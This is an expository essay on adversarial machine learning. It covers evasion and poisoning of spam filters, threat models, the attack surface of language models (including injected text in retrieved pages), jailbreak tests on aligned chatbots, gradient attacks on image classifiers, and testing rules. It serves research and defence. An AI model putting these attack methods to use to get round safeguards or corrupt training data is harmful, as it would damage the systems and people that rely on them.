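# Adversarial attacks as a research method for finding the limits of machine learning models in training and at inference

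## Training, inference and the attacker's means

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is a deliberate attempt to make the model fail. The attacker may want it to misclassify an image, label a malicious program as harmless, reveal its training data, or do something its developer meant to prevent. Criminals attack models for gain, while researchers in the field of adversarial machine learning attack them to find failures before criminals do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to work on spam filters in 2004. It drew wide attention ten years later, after researchers discovered that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks. Researchers have since attacked malware detectors, chatbots and software agents.

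Much depends on when the attacker gets in: while the developer is still building the model, or after the model has gone into use.

### A model, its loss and its gradient

A model is a function that takes an input x, such as the words of an email or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output f(x; w), such as "spam" or "cat". The parameters w are the numbers inside the function that determine which inputs produce which outputs. Lowd and Meek studied models of about the simplest kind in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. Each word has a weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. Their filters had just under 290,000 features, most of them words.

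A neural network is a larger function of the same general sort. It passes the input through layers of simple connected units, and its parameters are mostly the strengths of those connections, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The largest language models have a trillion or more parameters.

Nobody sets these numbers by hand. Training finds them from examples. In the commonest textbook case, supervised learning, the developer has a training set D of inputs x₁ to xₙ, each with its correct label y, and a loss function ℓ that returns zero for a right answer and a larger number for a worse one. Adding up over the whole set gives the total loss:

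L(D, w) = ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)

Training is a search for the w that makes L as small as possible. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes the problem this way and names an assumption that often underlies it. This assumption, stationarity, is that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training set, but an attacker has a reason to make it false.

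For neural networks the search runs on gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry tells how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases while the others stay put. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient therefore lowers the loss a little:

w ← w − η ∇L(D, w)

Here η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient. Training repeats this step many times, usually estimating the gradient from a small batch of examples each time. Every example in the training set contributes a term to the gradient, so whoever supplied the example has a small influence on the final value of w.

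During inference, the trained model is applied to new inputs x while its parameters w stay fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows which changes to the input would raise the loss fastest, and attackers who can see inside a model use it heavily.

### One spam filter, two attackers

A spammer whose mail is blocked can reword the message without changing the filter. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam to the filters, because spammers were already padding their mail with such words. The most frequent words in ordinary English helped, but the spammer needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam were much more efficient, and fewer than 150 were enough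 with the best word list for each filter.

All of that was guesswork, without feedback from the filter. A spammer who could send test messages and see how the filter classified them needed only 30 words. The spammer alters a legitimate message one word at a time until the filter classifies it as spam, at which point the message is just over the threshold. Any word that changes this message's classification back to "legitimate" must have a negative weight, so the spammer adds it to the list.

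The other attacker targets w. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns by counting, without gradients. If a share s of the spam in the training set and a share h of the legitimate mail contain a given word, the word's raw score is s / (s + h), which ranges from 0 (found only in legitimate mail) to 1 (found only in spam). The attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words, in one version an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The victim's system correctly labels these messages as spam and trains on them.

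Suppose an engineering firm has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "gasket" occurs in ten of the legitimate ones and in no spam, so its score is 0. After 101 dictionary messages, s is 101/5,101 and h is still 10/5,000, which raises the score of "gasket" to 0.91. The scores of thousands of other uncommon words rise at the same time, and the filter starts sending the firm's legitimate mail to the spam folder.

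Nelson and colleagues found that adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, damaged a spam filter so badly that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. They acknowledge that this percentage understates the size of the attack because the messages are very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training set. A narrower version of the attack uses only words the attacker expects in one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. With 300 attack messages and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, this version changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targeted emails.

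Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier test of milder contamination, a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University that added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of mail it marks as spam that really is spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Barreno and colleagues called the two kinds of attack *causative* and *exploratory*. A causative attack alters training by influencing the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works on the finished model, by probing it or analysing it offline. Biggio and Roli equate these terms with the now common "poisoning" and "evasion", though "exploratory" is slightly broader than "evasion" because it also covers queries meant only to discover something about the model. Barreno and colleagues also classified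 attacks by whether the attacker cares about particular inputs (*targeted*) or any input will do (*indiscriminate*), and by whether the aim is to get something past the model or to make it useless.

The line between training and inference is less clear in systems that keep learning. Barreno and colleagues warned that an online learner, which trains continuously on incoming data, gives an attacker ongoing opportunities to shape it, and that gradual corruption may be hard to notice. Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining makes the good-word attack less effective. Retraining can therefore help a spam filter catch reworded messages while also giving an attacker a way to corrupt its training data.

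Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) consider poisoning difficult to mount in practice, but their taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three documented cases, all against systems that kept updating themselves from what the public sent in. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's filter. In the third case, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware sample to a virus-sharing platform so that the VirusTotal scanning service would misclassify that ransomware.

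### The life of a language model

Many more parties handle a large language model than a mail filter, which may have a single owner and a single source of data. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) divide a large language model's life into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance after release.

Training a language model starts with text from web crawls, code repositories, books, forums and scientific articles. There is too much of it for people to read it all. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

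Pretraining then teaches the model to predict each token in this text from the ones before it. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. No one has to label the text, because the next token is already the correct answer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), pretraining is often the stage that takes the most data and computing power.

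A pretrained language model can continue any text, including text the developer would rather it didn't. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Often, people first write example answers for the model to imitate. Other people then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse some requests, among other things.

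Developers can release a model in two main ways. They can keep the parameters private and answer queries over the internet, or publish the parameters for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a model cannot be recalled once its parameters are published, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. Other companies often fine-tune either kind of model again or build it into their own software.

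In use, the software around a model usually combines the user's request with other text into one long input. This text can include the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), documents fetched from a database or the web (retrieval-augmented generation), and sometimes notes kept from earlier sessions. In an agent, the software also carries out actions that the model's output calls for, such as running a program or sending an email, and feeds the results back in as more input. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems here to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so a sentence in a retrieved web page arrives as tokens, like the user's request. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

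| Stage | Parameters | Who can reach it, besides the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | not yet set | anyone whose text a crawler picks up |
| Pretraining | changing | insiders; suppliers of the training software |
| Fine-tuning | changing | people who write or rate example answers; customers who fine-tune the model |
| Release | fixed, unless a recipient alters them | whoever hosts or repackages the files; everyone, if the parameters are public |
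| Prompting | fixed | every user |
| Retrieval and memory | fixed | authors of any page, email or document the system may read |
| Tools and agents | fixed | makers of the tools; authors of whatever the tools return |

The attack in the memory row belongs to inference because it leaves the weights w unchanged, and deleting the malicious note removes the cause. It still resembles poisoning, since a note the system saves today can change its behaviour next week.

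### The threat model

The table shows the attack surface, which is every point where someone could attack the system. Researchers describe a particular attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities separately, in a threat model.

For predictive systems, which classify or forecast, Vassilev and colleagues recognise three goals of attack. An attack on *availability* keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service. Examples are the dictionary attack on SpamBayes and inputs that make a model run slowly and use more energy. An attack on *integrity* makes the model produce the answer the attacker wants, as when spam reaches the inbox. An attack on *privacy* extracts information, such as whether a certain patient's record was in the training set or what the model's parameters are.

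Generative systems, which produce text or images, face all of these and also *misuse*, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the output. The attacker is often the user, in which case the model produces what its user wants and the harm falls on somebody else.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters, which Biggio and Roli write as (D, X, f, w). Few real attackers know that much, but researchers assume it to test how a system performs in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and look at the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge. For example, an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters might train a substitute on similar data and hope that inputs that cause errors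 in the substitute also cause errors in the target.

Biggio and Roli doubt that a pure black box exists. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for, and must also know roughly what it examines. If the detector analyzes programs as they run, adding code that never runs will achieve nothing. Barreno and colleagues went further and assumed, following standard security practice, that the learning algorithm is public.

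As for capabilities, Vassilev and colleagues list six for predictive systems:

- **Training data control:** inserting or modifying some of the training examples.
- **Model control:** changing the parameters themselves.
- **Test data control:** altering the inputs that the model receives at inference.
- **Source code control:** tampering with the learning algorithm or the libraries it uses.
- **Query access:** submitting inputs and seeing the predictions.
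- **Label limit:** a restriction more than a power. The attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels.

Some attacks require a combination of capabilities. A backdoor attack, for instance, requires control of training data to plant the behaviour and control of test data to trigger it. The list for generative systems is shorter, with four capabilities: training data control, model control, query access and *resource control*. Resource control, which is new to the list, is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read during use, and an outsider who runs a website may have only this capability.

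A usable threat model also includes a limit on how much the attacker may change. For images this is usually a perturbation budget ε, the largest alteration allowed to the picture. For malware, the altered program must still do its damage. For spam, the limit might be a number of added words or a share of the training mail. Such details can determine what an attack achieves. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write the body of a message but not its headers, and assumed that the filter would always learn the message as spam. Under these conditions, the attacker can keep legitimate mail out of the inbox. They note that more powerful attacks might also put spam in the inbox if some of the attack messages could enter training as legitimate.

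## Why researchers attack the models they study

A threat model describes an attacker, but someone still has to carry out the attacks. If the developer leaves that to real attackers, the attacks happen after release and harm users.

### The arms race over image spam

Until 2005, spammers evaded filters mostly by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. Then they moved the message into an attached picture, which word-counting filters could not read. Filter designers responded with OCR software, which extracts text from pictures, and with digital fingerprints of known spam pictures. Spammers added random noise to each picture, which made the letters hard for OCR to read and gave every copy a new fingerprint. Biggio and Roli note the irony that the results resembled CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out spammers' own programs. Designers then trained classifiers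 that could tell spam from ordinary photographs and charts by their visual features.

Image spam peaked in 2006 and 2007 and then declined. Whether classifiers caused the decline is debatable, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014). Images take longer to make than text and use more bandwidth, so spammers may have found them too expensive. Their next move would probably have been to imitate the features of legitimate images by using more colours and elements, which would have made the files larger and the spam even more expensive.

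This was a *reactive* arms race. The attacker studies the current filter and finds a way round it. After the new attack has done damage, the designer collects examples of it and retrains the filter, and the attacker starts again.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed running the race inside the design process instead. In their *proactive* cycle, the designer takes both sides:

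1. Model the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities.
2. Work out the best attack open to such an attacker, and simulate it.
3. Measure the damage and, if it is serious, change the classifier.
4. Repeat with the changed classifier, and only then deploy it.

Ordinary testing cannot replace step 2. Developers commonly estimate future accuracy by cross-validation, in which they divide their data into parts, train on some, test on the rest, and rotate. The estimate therefore depends on stationarity, the assumption that future data will follow the same distribution as the data already collected, and an attacker has a reason to break that assumption. Biggio and colleagues instead describe training and test data by separate distributions, p_tr and p_ts. They split each distribution into the share of every class, p(Y), and what the members of a class look like, p(X|Y). Without an attack, both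 parts are the same for training and testing. To simulate an attack, the designer changes only the parts the attacker controls.

The good-word attack on a spam filter, for example, changes only p_ts(X|spam). The designer adds words to the spam in the test set and leaves the legitimate mail and all the training data alone. For the dictionary attack, the designer changes the training set so that it contains more spam and the spam is more unusual. The usual tools for training and measuring still work.

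A designer can simulate only the attacks that somebody thinks of. A team simulating attacks on its spam filter in 2004 would have missed image spam unless someone had thought of putting the text in images. The designer can still expect to gain time, because attackers need more effort and skill to find the next weakness.

The result of a test also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves last. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that an attack procedure which ignores the defender's model always produces the same distribution of inputs. A defender who moves last can train on samples from that distribution. If the attacker moves last, they can fit the attack to the finished model. A test in which the defender moved last is therefore weak evidence about the robustness of a product that anyone can study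 after its release.

### Crime, bad luck and the gap with people

Many researchers attack models for reasons other than defence against real attackers, which is only one of three common motives given in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). The defence motive applies where someone profits from a model's mistakes, such as a malware author or an advertiser trying to get past an ad blocker. The most popular example in the literature is an altered road sign that confuses a self-driving car, but Carlini and colleagues consider it weaker because few attackers have a financial reason to harm such cars.

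Researchers also attack models to learn how badly a system can behave, whether the cause is an attacker or an accident. A self-driving car, for example, will meet odd combinations of light, weather and debris that no test set contains. If a determined adversary cannot make the car's vision system fail, chance conditions are unlikely to.

The last reason researchers attack models is to measure the gap between machines and people. On many image collections, models are about as accurate as people, yet an adversary can often reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, far below that of the least informed person. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. They add that some adversarial examples also fool people who have little time to look.

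Researchers' reasons for attacking a model affect how they design the test. A team protecting a spam filter from senders who cannot see inside it may reasonably run a black-box test. A team looking for the worst case for a car's vision system has no reason to limit what its simulated attacker knows.

Two groups arrived at nearly the same attack on neural networks from different motives. Biggio and Roli recount that their group wanted to get malware and spam past detectors. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see what a deep network had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's output. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly, but the altered pictures looked the same as the originals.

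### One in a billion

Suppose that a system fails on one input in a billion, and that a tester tries a million inputs at random. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.0009995,

or just under 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is to tell such a system from one that never fails. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault, the tester would need about three billion inputs. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would meet it about every ten days.

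A search that learns from each attempt may do much better. For example, a model might fail only when thirty yes-or-no features of the input all have particular values. There are 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion, so random testing faces roughly the odds above. But if the tester can see the model's confidence in the right answer, and that confidence drops slightly each time one more feature is set to the value required for failure, the tester can flip one feature at a time, keeping each flip that lowers the confidence and undoing the others. This reaches the failure in at most 31 queries. Lowd and Meek's spammer did something similar with words by sending test messages to the filter.

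This method works only if there is a slope to follow. If the tester can see only whether the model's answer is right, and the answer stays right until the thirtieth feature is in place, the tester has to guess again. Neural networks usually have such a slope, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives its direction.

What the search is looking for has an exact definition. Ordinary testing estimates the average loss, E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where E means the average over inputs x and their correct labels y as they naturally occur. The worst-case loss replaces each input with the most damaging alteration that the threat model allows:

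E[ max ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum taken over every x′ for which d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here d measures the distance between the original and the altered input, for instance the largest change to any one pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget. The formula finds the highest loss that any allowed alteration causes for each picture, then averages these losses over all pictures. When ε = 0, it gives the ordinary average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is 1 minus the robust accuracy.

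A few hundred or a few thousand samples are often enough to estimate an average, but finding the maximum is harder. If each pixel in a 28-by-28 greyscale image can only go up by ε, go down by ε or stay the same, there are already 3⁷⁸⁴ versions of the image, a number with 375 digits. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing the maximum exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is efficient in every case. Researchers therefore run an attack and record the worst input it finds.

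### What a failed attack is worth

Suppose a classifier gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right, and an attack finds allowed alterations that make it misclassify 300 of those 950. Its measured robust accuracy is 65%. The 300 failures are certain, because anyone can check the altered pictures. The other 650 pictures may have no such alteration, or the attack may have failed to find it. If a better attack succeeds on 200 more, the figure falls to 45%. No later attack can raise it, because a picture counts as a failure once any attack has succeeded on it.

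Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those pictures. A developer who wants to promise safety needs a lower bound, so Gilmer and colleagues call the reported scores potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction". Only a proof, known as certified robustness, gives a lower bound.

The evidence needed to refute a robustness claim depends on the claim. One altered picture disproves "no change within ε alters the answer". To disprove "robust accuracy is at least 60%", an attacker must make the model fail on enough pictures to bring the measured accuracy below 60%. Either attack must stay within the stated budget. Carlini and colleagues do not count attacks outside the budget as breaking the defence, but consider them useful research because they may show that the defence has little practical value. They observe that a claim of robustness without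 a threat model is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

Researchers have more than once mistaken a failed attack for evidence that a model was robust. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attack on a version with a nonlinear decision rule succeeded with only 0.025% of the malicious files they tried, so they concluded that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. Biggio and Roli explain that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. Their group designed an attack that evaded nonlinear classifiers, and Šrndić and Laskov then used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

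Something similar happened ten years later with chatbots. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether any valid input would make a well-behaved model produce toxic text, without assuming a particular attacker. They ran two existing text attacks on Vicuna, an open model fine-tuned to avoid such output. Neither attack succeeded more than 8% of the time, which could easily have been mistaken for robustness. But brute force found inputs that worked, and the attacks missed them even when the researchers knew one existed. For models that also accept images, the team succeeded easily by altering the image.

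Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than originally reported. So a failed attack is evidence of a model's robustness only to the extent that the attack was good, and the best candidates for a good attack are adaptive ones, designed against the specific defence.

### Accuracy as the attack grows stronger

Robust accuracy at a single ε can also mislead. Biggio and Roli recommend a *security evaluation curve*, which plots a model's performance against the strength of the attack, starting from no attack. The horizontal axis is ε for altered inputs and the number of malicious training examples for poisoning. The table gives the points of two such curves, using invented numbers.

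| Perturbation budget ε | Classifier A, % correct | Classifier B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 92 | 97 |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 87 | 76 |
| 4 | 80 | 41 |
| 8 | 62 | 7 |

A developer who tested only on clean data would choose B, but the curves cross at ε = 1, and beyond that B is the worse choice by a widening margin.

Whether to deploy A or B depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose that a share p of all inputs comes from attackers with a budget of 4, and the rest are clean. B scores 5 points higher than A on the clean inputs and 39 points lower on the others, so A is better overall once 39p exceeds 5(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 11%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison for real models, in which a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. This kind of comparison assumes that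 all errors are equally bad, but in a spam filter, losing an important email is worse than letting one advertisement through.

A defence can work against weak attacks and fail against stronger ones. Biggio and Roli describe tests on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects. They added a defence that rejected inputs too unlike the training examples. It helped against small alterations but caused a few extra mistakes when nobody was attacking. It stopped working against larger alterations because the network's internal representation of an altered detergent bottle became indistinguishable from that of, for example, a cup, even though the picture still looked nothing like a cup.

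Biggio and Roli also criticise the habit of looking only for the smallest change that fools a model. That is a sensible way to study the model's sensitivity, but a real attacker who could change the input by a given amount would use all of that amount to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

### Toy games

Gilmer and colleagues doubted the assumption behind this work that attackers care how much they change a picture. They surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found that all of them used nearly the same setup, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may alter it slightly. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

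Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The wind knocks signs over too, so the cars' designers have to plan for missing signs anyway. The image spammers made their pictures from scratch, and someone illegally streaming a boxing match can get past a copyright detector by cropping the video or putting a wide border around it, since viewers will tolerate that.

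Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will make a mistake on an ordinary input. Every defence they surveyed is vulnerable to it, because the defended models still make some mistakes on ordinary data. Many of the defences increased the number of these mistakes, which made the attack more likely to work.

Researchers attacked the best defence then available for handwritten-digit classifiers, which nobody had broken within the rules it was designed for. They left the digit alone and changed the background as much as they liked, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

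Carlini and colleagues call the small-change threat model "highly limited" and agree that robustness to small changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. But they consider it almost certain that a model which fails under small changes will also fail when attackers have more freedom. If that is right, small-change attacks can still refute claims about a model, even though surviving them is weak evidence that it would withstand realistic attacks. For example, someone who claims that a classifier recognises signs the way people do has to explain why it misclassifies a sign that looks unchanged to people, even if no vandal would ever paint that sign.

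Ian Goodfellow, an author of both papers, recorded a partial dissent in the 2018 one. For security, the number of errors a model makes often matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. A random mistake on a test set may have none of those properties. Goodfellow also defended research on small changes as basic science that may bear on security later.

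The objection seems right about defence papers that promise security. Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed small changes to inputs as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues report that the best solutions do not seem to. The objection applies much less to attack papers meant to disprove a general claim, because a single setting in which the claim fails is enough to disprove it.

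### Publishing attacks

Criminals can also use the attacks that researchers publish. Biggio and Roli mention phishing kits, programs that break into poorly protected websites and hide fraudulent pages there. These kits let people without much skill run attacks that someone else worked out, and ready-made attacks on models could spread in the same way. If a model's parameters are already public, there may be no way to fix every copy.

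The case for openness starts from Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning. A defender may keep a small secret, comparable to an encryption key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system, but the defence method itself should not be secret. If attackers will learn the method anyway, secrecy mostly hampers the researchers who could have found its mistakes. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask the inventors of defences to release their code and trained models. One team that re-examined a group of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating their security.

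Published attacks have also helped researchers correct errors. Šrndić and Laskov could revise their conclusion about PDF detectors because another group had described a better attack. The image spammers managed without help from the research literature.

These arguments support publishing attack methods more than publishing working inputs. Other developers can use a method to test their own models, but an input that works against a product in use mainly helps people who want to misuse that product, at least until its developer has fixed the flaw. Researchers can therefore reasonably warn the developer first, and publish the objective, the algorithm and the success rate without the working inputs.

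### Testing before release

Developers do not always think about attackers unprompted. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that concern about attacks on models was associated with education or work experience in cybersecurity, but not with a background in machine learning. With only 12 respondents, the lack of an association with machine learning could easily be due to chance.

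In the European Union, the AI Act (*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to identify and reduce systemic risks. These are risks of large-scale harm, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. The European Commission presumes that a model poses them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, developers should test a model especially before it first goes on the market, using their own staff or independent outsiders, as appropriate.

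The duty dates from 2 August 2025. Enforcement began a year later, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. Developers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice until a European standard is available.

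Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets no pass mark for adversarial testing, so a developer could in principle run weak attacks, record that they failed, and have records that look clean. This is why the AI Office's right to examine the model itself matters.

For high-risk AI systems, a legal category with stricter requirements, the European Commission's *Article 15* separately calls for measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The European Commission notes that lawmakers have postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

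American rules leave more to developers. California's Senate Bill 53 relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check the claims. Ziosi et al. (2026) describe this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, and note that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

Federal testing in the US is voluntary and largely secret. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of how well models can hack. Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the government finalised the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).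 These tests measure what a model can do to other people's computers, so a good score does not show whether an attacker can get past the model's own safeguards.

Participating developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

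Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests new models, but developers can refuse. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports in September that neither company would give the institute access to its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month. The institute did publish results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December.

Outside testers may also depend on the developer for their income. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres for the American assessments. These centres have contracts that restrict outside work, and they do not need money from the companies whose models they would examine.

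## Attacks on the inputs of a trained classifier

An attacker who cannot change a trained classifier's parameters can still choose its input. The attacker then searches for the input that produces the worst-case loss, and a rough approximation is enough to cause errors in ordinary image classifiers.

### One step along the gradient

Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. Write δ for the change and g for ∇ₓL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. When δ is small,

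L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Each pixel has its own term in this sum, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and uses the whole budget. Doing this for every pixel gives

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called this the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs only one gradient.

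For a linear model, the approximation is exact. Take a classifier that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. The attacker may change each input by ε = 0.01. Moving every input in the direction that lowers the total reduces it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the attacker picks each direction at random instead, most of the changes cancel out, and the total moves by about √1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03 (one standard deviation).

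A picture with a score of 0.5 is therefore safe from random changes, because at least 750 of the 1,000 coin flips would have to come out the harmful way, which has a chance of less than one in 10⁵⁴. The directed attack needs just over half its budget. The attack's advantage over random noise is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 32 here and about 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

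The method also works on real networks, which are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a neural network trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the digits remained easy for people to read, but the network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training a network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, as that network still misclassified 86.2% of the attacked digits.

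### Many steps, and the smallest change that works

The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the starting point, but in a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves away from that point. A larger budget may therefore raise the error rate only a little. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in which the error rate stayed at roughly 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

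*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to that limit. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss. Attackers often run it from several random starting points within the budget.

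Any search of this kind might get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested for this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each picture they examined. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but the losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will find much better maxima. The experiments support this conjecture but don't prove it, and they don't show whether other kinds of attack could do better.

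PGD answers a yes-or-no question about one budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead searched for the smallest change that turns a picture into a chosen target class. Their attack minimises

distance(x, x′) + c·max(m(x′), 0)

where m(x′) is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the target class. The second term is zero once the target class has the top score, and from then on the search only shrinks the change. The constant c sets the balance. If c is too small, the attack leaves the picture nearly alone and fails; if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by binary search, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 steps each.

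"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" presents three versions of an attack, each designed to keep a different measure of change to the picture small: the number of pixels changed, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered pictures, or the largest change to any one pixel. Tested on an ImageNet classifier with randomly chosen target classes, the third version succeeded every time, with an average largest change of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fast gradient sign method succeeded 2% of the time, and an iterated version of it reached 99% with somewhat larger changes. When any wrong answer counted as success, the fast method also succeeded on every picture. An attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless its goal is stated, because forcing a particular mistake is much harder than causing any mistake at all.

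Finding the smallest change that makes the classifier fail on each input also gives more information than testing whether it fails at a single ε. If the smallest changes for four pictures are 0.002, 0.004, 0.009 and 0.02, the robust accuracy on them is 50% at ε = 0.005 and 25% at ε = 0.01. The same four measurements give the robust accuracy at every other ε, and therefore the whole security evaluation curve.

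### Attacking without the gradient

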